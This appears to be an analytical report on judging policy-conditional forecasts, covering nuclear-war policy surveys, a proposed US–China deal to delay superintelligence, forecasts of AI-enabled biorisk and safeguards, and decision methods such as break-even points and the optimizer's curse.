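An auditor can test a forecast of the outcome under one policy if the forecast's condition roughly held, though one case is weak evidence about a probability. Testing a forecast difference between two policies also requires an estimate of what would have happened under the other policy, and the test is only as precise as that estimate. If reasonable estimates of Brexit's cost run from 6% to 10%, they are evidence against a forecast of 1% but can't show whether 7% or 9% was more accurate. Ranking the policies takes less precision, because the auditor only has to know which came out ahead, so the Brexit estimates can support a ranking by GDP even though economists argue about the size of the loss. In the stimulus case, the unemployment figures alone aren't enough to rank the options.

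Any conclusion about forecasters in general also depends on the choice of cases. The stimulus and Brexit forecasts are famous partly because they went wrong in public. Suppose advisers give each of 100 plans an 80% chance of success, and 80 succeed, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If journalists write about all 20 failures but only 8 of the 80 successes, readers will think that plans given an 80% chance succeed only 29% of the time.

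Auditing every adopted policy would avoid this problem, but the forecasts could still look too optimistic because ministries tend to adopt plans with high forecasts. Suppose two plans each have a 50% chance of success, and each forecast is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, independently of the other. The ministry adopts the plan with the higher forecast. Three times in four, at least one forecast will be 60%, and otherwise both will be 40%. The forecasts for adopted plans will therefore average 55%, which is five points too high, even though the advisers have no bias.

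The best protection is to decide what to audit before anyone knows the results. The OBR publishes an evaluation of its forecasts every year, whether or not they have caused a scandal, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2019) covers forecasts from before and after the referendum. A ministry could keep a list of all its policy-conditional forecasts, including those for plans it rejected. For each one, it would record the assumptions, the baseline, the audit date and the comparison it will use to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It should also keep the model so that auditors can rerun it with the conditions that actually occurred.

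## Probabilities of catastrophe under alternative policies

Checking forecasts of nuclear war against outcomes would reveal little about their accuracy. Suppose one group of advisers puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% and another puts it at 1%. If none occurs, the first group will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 99%, so two decades without a catastrophe would favour the second group by only 1.04 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first group by 5 to 1. Forecasts of how a policy would change the risk are even harder to check, because researchers can't run a trial on nuclear powers.

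### Six policies against nuclear war

In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, the median answer was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Answers differed more within each group than the two medians differed from each other. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers from 0.15% to 2.3%.

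In a second round, 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters estimated how the risk would change if governments adopted each of six policies alone, and if they adopted all six together. The researchers told them to count only changes the policy itself would cause, so anyone who followed the instruction gave an interventional estimate.

The table shows the median reduction in risk, first as a share of each person's own estimate and then in percentage points.

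| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% (0.85 points) | 15% (0.1 points) |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways it might launch by mistake | 20% (0.5) | 10% (0.1) |
| Joint rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% (0.5) | 7% (0.04) |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% (0.05) | 5% (0.01) |
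| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% (0.1) | 3% (0.02) |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% (0.01) | 3% (0.01) |
| All six | 50% (2) | 42% (0.3) |

The two groups ranked the policies almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* notes that ending the president's sole authority ranked poorly despite getting a lot of public discussion. About a tenth of participants thought it would raise the risk because a slower American response might weaken deterrence.

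As with the whole package, the effects are similar in relative terms but differ greatly in percentage points. For the crisis network, a 25% cut in a 5% risk lowers it by 1.25 percentage points, about eight times the 0.15-point reduction from a 15% cut in a 1% risk.

The table's figures in percentage points are lower than these, at 0.85 and 0.1, because they are medians of each person's own reduction. The two calculations can give very different results. For the treaty on bomb material, 9% of 5% is 0.45 percentage points, but the median expert reduction is 0.01. Since 42% of experts expected no effect, the median falls among the smallest of the remaining answers. Neither figure is wrong, but a government that multiplies one published median by another could overstate the typical expert's view by a factor of 45.

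### What the whole package adds

The estimates for all six policies together are a check on the estimates for each one. How much the package should achieve depends on whether the policies prevent the same wars. If they all do, the package is only as good as its best policy. If each prevents different wars, the reductions add up. Between these extremes, each policy might remove a fixed share of whatever risk the others leave. For the experts, the remaining risk would then be

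0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91 = 35%,

which is a reduction of 65%.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction if all six prevent the same wars | 25% | 15% |
| Reduction if each removes a fixed share of what is left | 65% | 36% |
| Reduction if each prevents different wars | 94% | 43% |
| Stated reduction for the package | 50% | 42% |

The experts' 50% suggests that they expected some overlap. This is sensible, because either a crisis network or a failsafe review could stop a war that begins with a false alarm. The superforecasters' 42% is almost the sum of the separate effects, as if the policies hardly overlapped. They may have thought some policies would help others work. They may also have reverted to the observational reading, since nuclear powers that all agreed to six treaties and reforms would plainly be on friendlier terms than they are now.

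The mismatch may instead come from using medians. Suppose three forecasters consider three policies, and each thinks that a different one would halve the risk and that the other two would do nothing. The median effect of every policy is zero, so multiplying the medians would make the package look useless, even though all three forecasters expect it to halve the risk. To find out whether people were inconsistent, the researchers would have to multiply each person's six answers and compare the result with that person's answer for the package. With only 37 superforecasters in this part of the analysis, the gap between 36% and 42% is weak evidence for any explanation.

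The overlap matters to a government that can't secure all six measures. If the crisis network and failsafe reviews each remove a fixed share of the risk, then by the experts' figures these two alone would cut it by 40%. The other four would add only ten percentage points to reach the stated 50%.

### Plans for advanced AI

Estimates of the risk from AI under different policies mostly come from individuals, and the policies they consider are much broader in scope than a crisis network. In July 2026 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a recommendation called Plan A (unrelated to the ministry's plan A). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from about 2030 to 2040.

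Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), inspectors from the two countries would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could monitor. Developers would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems had reached the level of the best human experts, and spend years using those systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

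Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives the project considered. The United States could sabotage its rivals to gain time, a leading developer could use up its lead on safety work, developers could race, or governments could shut the research down.

In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with the deal, and thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. The project gives the deal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already revised his own estimate of that chance.

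Suppose the risk is 50% with a race and 15% with the deal, and the deal has a 10% chance. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 50% = 46.5%.

Raising the chance of a deal by one percentage point would cut the risk by 0.35 percentage points. That is slightly more than the reduction the median superforecaster expected from all six nuclear policies combined, so anyone who accepted these figures would prioritize the deal over almost everything else.

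But the 35-point gap is not an estimate of the deal's effect. Losing control of AI may not be the same outcome as "total catastrophe". If the United States and China sign such a deal, something has probably already frightened them badly, and they might have been more careful even without it. The condition is also vague. Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts of it are goals and which are predictions. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States makes only good choices, and Kokotajlo says the safety problem is probably solvable if governments carry out the plan really well. A president deciding whether to sign needs to know the risk if the deal is signed, including the chance that later presidents carry it out badly.

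The figures are judgements supported by a detailed scenario rather than past cases, and readers have disputed different ones. Some object that America or China would never agree to the deal. This objection applies to the 5–20% figure and, even if right, would not change the 15% figure. The journalist Timothy Lee rejects the baseline because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, so he sees little risk for the deal to remove.

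Other critics dispute the 15% itself. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal would hold back software while computing power kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would therefore be 25 times faster than if nobody had signed it, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. Under the plan, each side could respond by destroying the chips the other had added since the deal began.

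The overall risk then depends heavily on how long the deal lasts. Suppose the risk is 5% if it holds and 70% if it collapses. An overall risk of 15% implies about a 15% chance of collapse. If the chance of collapse is 40%, the overall risk is 31%. *Introducing Plan A* mentions as precedents both the START treaties, which limited American and Russian weapons for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

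Nate Soares thinks the plan would probably fail as written, because people working with AI systems on safety would convince themselves of wrong answers, but he thinks it might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade governments to shut the research down. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had only skimmed the plan, gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if AI research continues in anything like its present form.

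### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Slightly more evidence supports forecasts of how AI affects epidemic risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

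The experts also considered two safeguards. Under the first, governments would require developers to keep the inner workings of leading models private and to stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. According to the study's short memo, the two measures together brought the estimated risk back close to the baseline, whether AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus.

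If that is right, the safeguards could remove most of the extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk, which amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. It would be surprising if they worked that well, because a rule that keeps future models private can't recall a capable one that people have already downloaded, and a determined buyer might find a DNA supplier outside the major economies. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may also include more than the direct effect of these abilities, because if AI has them by a given year, it is also advancing quickly in other ways.

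The forecasters did not expect the abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that some had already arrived. Conditional forecasts are therefore worth asking for even from people who may misjudge whether or when the condition will be met. A single forecast for 2028 would have included their mistake about timing. With the conditional figures, a government can see that the risk is now above 0.3% by the experts' own reasoning, though not necessarily as high as 1.5%, because only some of the abilities have arrived.

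In the laboratory trial, however, language models did not measurably help novices in 2025. Parry and colleagues told 65 of their forecasters this result and asked them again for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the probability they would give if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and only 5% without them, and the median was 0.7%.

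### Are such figures too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to researchers making such estimates or to companies using them. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and they see only three possible sources for one.

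A forecaster could base a probability of extinction by AI on past cases, theory or her own judgement. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers, but nobody has records of anything similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones because physics connects the two, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if she had a good record, but a good record on elections is little evidence that she can forecast extinction.

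Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better.

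Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem, because their two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on the ordinary ones hides the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 100,000 questions are then enough to tell them apart, and only the 1,000 or so about rare events affect the comparison. Gross exaggeration can be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, her estimates were probably too high, since a true 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, because nobody has 300 independent chances of extinction to learn from.

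They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Kokotajlo gives the same figure for his preferred plan and compares that risk to Russian roulette.

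The usual reply, as with Mattis's objection to forecasting military action, is that choosing a policy already implies a forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 billion a year and would help prevent a catastrophe that would do 10 trillion in damage. A government that weighs costs against expected benefits and still rejects the safeguard is acting as if the safeguard would cut the yearly risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. The reply is correct, but it only shows that there is a threshold, not whether the safeguard's actual effect is above or below it.

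Narayanan and Kapoor need forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a claim about a policy's effect on an unprecedented outcome. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and one reader replied that governments should also check that the same policies do good if the risk is high. Another reader objected that a single probability of doom has no clear baseline, because it already includes whatever companies and governments will do about safety. This is a good objection to a single number, but it is much weaker against estimates of the risk with and without a specific policy, which the nuclear survey collected.

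Another reply is that numbers reveal disagreements. Experts and superforecasters could all have signed a statement that a crisis network would "significantly reduce the risk of nuclear war" without anyone learning that their estimates of the reduction differed eightfold.

The nuclear survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the level of risk, because the experts' estimates are too scattered to justify any particular figure. The Carnegie workshops produced an even wider spread. A third of the participants gave at least one incoherent answer, though the researchers had to drop fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analysed. There is almost no track record to check. Williams and colleagues mention a 2005 survey in which 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but if the 20% was correct, there was an 80% chance of that outcome. Reciprocal scoring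 didn't help identify whom to believe about policies either, because people who predicted the experts' median well had much the same views on the policies as everyone else.

The survey is more useful for deciding what to do. The median expert thought that giving campaigners $500 million would raise the chance of a crisis network from 15% to 25%, and the median superforecaster thought it would raise it from 10% to 18%. Multiplying these increases by the reductions in the table, and by 10 million deaths, gives:

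- experts: 0.10 × 0.0085 × 10 million = 8,500 lives, or about $59,000 each;
- superforecasters: 0.08 × 0.001 × 10 million = 800 lives, or about $625,000 each.

American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the campaign looks worth funding on either estimate. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to calculate cost-effectiveness, partly because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, but allowing for that would strengthen the case for funding. The main risk is that both groups overrate the network or what campaigners can achieve, as forecasters often do with social programmes. But even the superforecasters' estimate would have to be 16 times too optimistic for the campaign not to be worth funding.

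In the follow-up to the laboratory trial, more than half of the 65 forecasters changed their estimates of biological risk, and the range of estimates narrowed. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that evidence hardly changes such forecasts. However, the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may be conformity.

Their case is strongest against the figures for the US–China deal. In the nuclear survey, nearly everyone thought the package would help, but they disagreed about how much. With the US–China deal, the critics disagree about whether it would make a catastrophe less likely or, if it collapsed, bring one on faster. Averaging Kokotajlo's 15% and the commenter's 98% could not settle that disagreement, but a study of why some arms treaties last and others collapse might narrow it.

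## Turning the forecasts into a choice

Suppose the ministry's advisers give plan A a 40% chance of success and plan B a 30% chance. The ministry first has to correct for optimism, because forecasters overestimate effects on average, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found in trials. If forecast effects are twice the true ones, the ten-point gap shrinks to five points. The rest of the calculation needs some invented inputs.

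| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for plans A and B | 40% and 30% | Invented |
| Share of the forecast effect to keep | Half | Forecasts of social science trials |
| Error left in each level after this correction (standard deviation) | 15 points | Invented |
| Correlation between the two errors | 0 to 0.95 | Invented |
| Value of success | 500 million | Invented |
| Cost of plans A and B | 100 million and 80 million | Invented |
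| Chance of success with neither plan | 10% | Invented |

If the errors have correlation *ρ*, the error of the difference is 15 × √(2(1 − *ρ*)) points. If the errors also follow a bell curve, this gives the chance that plan A is truly better.

| Correlation between the errors | Error of the difference | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 points | 59% |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 63% |
| 0.8 | 9.5 points | 70% |
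| 0.95 | 4.7 points | 85% |

If the plans cost the same and the ministry must adopt one of them, it should choose plan A in every row, but with much less confidence in the first row than in the last. In Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, single experts picked the better policy 65% of the time. This is roughly in line with the table, but it doesn't confirm the invented inputs, because it averages over pairs of policies with large and small predicted gaps.

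### When the difference is more reliable than the levels

The difference between two forecasts has a smaller error than either forecast only if the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. The correlation would probably be that high for two versions of the same home insulation scheme, since a recession or a shortage of builders would hurt both. It might not be for an insulation scheme and a new tax on gas, because one depends on builders and the other on how households respond to prices.

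A high correlation isn't enough if the advisers know one plan much better than the other. Suppose plan A extends an existing scheme and its level has an error of 5 points, while plan B is new and its level has an error of 25. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the error of the difference is

√(5² + 25² − 2 × 0.8 × 5 × 25) = 21 points,

as large as for two unrelated errors of 15.

If all the ministry's advisers favor plan A for the same bad reason, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error, and neither will subtracting one plan's forecast from the other's. A formula in Arbuzov's *Decision System Engineering* (2026) implies that averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes only as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

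### The winning forecast is probably too high

Even when advisers are unbiased, the highest forecast tends to be too high, as with the adopted plans whose forecasts averaged 55% when their true chance was 50%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options, and a 2007 correction gives the size of the overestimate. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, or about 13 points for independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

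Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can still be right. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, explains that the mistake is to believe that estimate. The mistake matters little if a ministry must adopt one of two equally expensive plans, but a lot if it is about to compare the chosen plan's estimated benefit with its cost. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviews papers that use a model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. In 25 of them (47%), the researchers defended the estimate by pointing to the model's predictive accuracy. That defense is inadequate because a model can be accurate on average while its estimate for the policy it selects is too high.

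Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. Shrinking unreliable forecasts more can reverse it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, set out the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence:

estimate = prior + *k* × (forecast − prior), where *k* = *v*²/(*v*² + *s*²).

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the prior belief and *s* is the error of the forecast. Suppose similar plans add 10 percentage points to the chance of success on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Advisers predict 16 points for a familiar plan, with an error of 5, and 20 points for a novel one, with an error of 20. The formula keeps 80% of the familiar plan's distance from the average but only 20% of the novel plan's, so the estimates become 14.8 and 12 points, and the familiar plan now has the higher estimate. Some of the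 measured tendency to overestimate effects may come from this same noise, so a ministry that halves its forecasts to correct for that tendency shouldn't then apply the formula in full.

### Comparing the plans with their costs

The levels of the forecasts matter if the ministry can decline both plans. If the chance of success is 10% when the ministry does nothing, the forecasts imply that plan A adds 30 percentage points and plan B adds 20. Each percentage point is worth 5 million.

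| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 million | 80 million |
| Net benefit if the forecast effect is right | +50 million | +20 million |
| Net benefit if the true effect is half as large | −25 million | −30 million |

Plan A beats plan B in both cases, but if the true effects are half as large as forecast, the ministry should adopt neither. Advisers could therefore rank the plans correctly and still lead the ministry to choose a plan that loses 25 million on average.

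Because nobody knows exactly how much to shrink the forecasts, it helps to calculate the break-even point. Plan A must add at least 100/500 = 20 points to cover its cost, which is two thirds of its forecast effect. Plan B must add at least 16 points, or four fifths of its forecast effect. Plan A is worth its extra 20 million if it beats plan B by at least 4 points, or 40% of the forecast gap. Officials can then debate whether plan A can realistically achieve two thirds of its forecast effect, which is easier than agreeing on a probability.

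A break-even point doesn't show whether the true value is above or below it, as the dispute over catastrophe estimates illustrated. It also depends on the baseline. If the chance of success without either plan were 20%, a forecast of 40% would mean that plan A adds exactly 20 points and only just breaks even, before any shrinking. British officials call break-even points switching values, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has chapters on switching values, sensitivity analysis and optimism bias.

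### What a pilot or a delay is worth

Better information is worth something only if it could change the choice. Suppose again that the plans cost the same and the ministry must adopt one. Let *g* be the estimated gap and *e* its error. The value of learning the true gap is

*e* × *φ*(*g*/*e*) − *g* × *Φ*(−*g*/*e*),

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is the area to the left of a point on it. With a gap of 5 points and an error of 9.5, this comes to 1.8 points, or 9 million. The ministry shouldn't pay more than that for any study of which plan is better. If the errors are uncorrelated, the figure rises to 31 million, because plan A is then more likely to be the wrong choice and the mistake would be larger.

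A pilot can be worthwhile even for a plan with an expected loss. After halving, plan A is expected to add 15 points and lose 25 million. Suppose it is equally likely to add 30 points or nothing. A pilot that shows which is true would let the ministry adopt the plan only if it works, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25 million. Any pilot that costs less than that is worth running.

A real pilot study can give the wrong result. If the result is right 80% of the time, plan A has an 80% chance of working after an encouraging result. Adopting it then gains an average of 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20 million. Encouraging results come half the time, so the pilot is worth 10 million. If the result were right less than two thirds of the time, even an encouraging one wouldn't justify adopting plan A, and the pilot would be worth nothing.

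Vivalt and Coville note that pilots run by charities often find larger effects than the full programmes achieve. If the national version of plan A achieved only two thirds of the effect seen in the pilot, it would add at most 20 points, just enough to break even. The ministry should allow for this before paying for the pilot.

Waiting also has a cost. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023) urges American regulators to consider how uncertain a rule's effects are, how easily they could revoke it, and what they would gain by postponing it. In the example, if the pilot takes a year and success a year later is worth 450 million instead of 500 million, the value of the 80% accurate pilot falls from 10 million to 4 million. Now suppose the ministry could start plan A immediately, find out within a year whether it works, and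 stop after spending 40 million if it doesn't. Starting now would then have an expected gain of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 5 million, compared with an expected loss of 25 million if the commitment were irreversible. That gain is more than the delayed pilot is worth, so the ministry could skip the pilot.

Vivalt suggests directing research towards questions on which language models' forecasts are uncertain and an answer could change a policy. The models' forecasts tended to have larger errors when their ranges were wider. Choosing the most promising tenth of effects by the top of the range instead of the average would have changed 21–40% of the selections. Using the top of the range could be a sensible way to choose what to pilot, since the ministry can drop a plan that fails, although a high top may only reflect a small, noisy study.

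Before the pilot's results arrive, the ministry should decide what result would change its choice. Vivalt and Coville showed evidence on development programmes to policymakers, aid staff and researchers. These participants responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Their 95% ranges would have been 31% narrower than the evidence justified. They paid more attention to precision when shown the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, so a pilot's report should state how many people took part.

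### Exact figures and overconfident ones

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether exact percentages are justified when forecasts are so uncertain, using 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used words, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The table shows the median increase in Brier score across 380 questions.

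| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal bands, such as "unlikely" | 1.2% | 10% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 55% |
| Two, such as "we judge" or nothing | 22% | 142% |

The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their scores were already so good, with a median of 0.032. Ordinary forecasters lost very little with seven categories. But "unlikely" covers 29% to 42% on the seven-band scale, so plans A and B would get the same word and the ministry would lose the comparison it had asked for. With three equal bands, rounding to the midpoints would turn 40% and 30% into 50% and 17%, more than tripling the gap.

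The forecasters were volunteers who weren't comparing policies, and on average they forecast only 76 days before a question closed. The result is still a good reason to record an adviser's 40% as 40% instead of rounding it, because rounding adds a new error to any the figure already has.

People who give precise probabilities can be badly overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgements about whether statements were true, made by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement.

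On a straight line between the results for 10% and 90%, a stated 40% corresponds to about 41% and a stated 30% to about 38%. In this rough illustration, the gap between the plans shrinks from ten percentage points to three, while plan A's probability hardly changes. Advisers can therefore sound suitably cautious about each plan and still exaggerate the difference between them. Halving this gap as well would be a mistake, because it would correct for exaggeration twice.

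The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. When Friedman gave one group a statement and another group its opposite, the average probabilities added up to 110%. If one group of advisers gives plan A a 40% chance of success and another gives it a 70% chance of failure, which implies a 30% chance of success, the average estimate of success is 35%. Asking about success for one plan and failure for the other could make two plans with the same chance of success look different.

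Most of these questions concerned present facts, and officials answered them quickly in a survey. They were even more overconfident on the smaller set of forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. Careful analysis may avoid this overconfidence, since an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were underconfident. Two minutes of reading about previous officials' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a worthwhile gain for so little effort, but answering 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.25.

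### Questions to ask about a figure

Some advisers will be reluctant to give a number. At a conference panel described by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that high-status forecasters have little to gain from giving explicit numbers and can lose status by being wrong. A minister who does get a number can ask the adviser the following questions.

| Question | Answers that should lower the figure's weight | What to doubt most |
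|---|---|---|
| Which version of the plan is this for, and what counts as success by when? | An earlier draft, or success left undefined | Level |
| What is the chance if we do nothing? | No figure, or one that assumes we might adopt the plan later | Difference from doing nothing |
| Did you assume that we impose the plan on today's situation? | "I thought about when a government would do this" | Difference and ranking |
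| What happened when others tried something similar? | No comparable cases, or only successes | Level |
| Who made the forecasts, and how have they done on similar questions? | One person, a group with the same outlook, or seniority offered in place of a record | All three |
| Does anyone gain if we choose this plan? | An undisclosed stake, or years of public support for it | Ranking |
| Did you judge both plans in the same way? | Different people, steps or lists of possible failures for each plan | Difference and ranking |
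| How far apart were the individual answers? | Two camps, with an average that nobody believes | Level |
| How far out could the gap between the plans be? | No range, or near certainty | Difference |
| What could you learn in six months that would change your answer? | "Nothing" | All three |

Giving a forecast less weight means moving it towards what the minister would have believed without it, which can raise or lower the figure. Suppose 20% of similar plans have succeeded, and the chance of success varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the adviser's answers suggest an error of 10 points, her forecast of 40% becomes 30%. If they suggest an error of 20 points, it becomes 24%. With the same 20-point error, a forecast of 5% would rise to 17%.

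A minister with time for only one question should probably ask how likely the desired outcome is if the government does nothing. An adviser who puts the chance at 40% with plan A and 35% without it is describing a weak plan, however good her forecasts are, because the plan adds only five percentage points.
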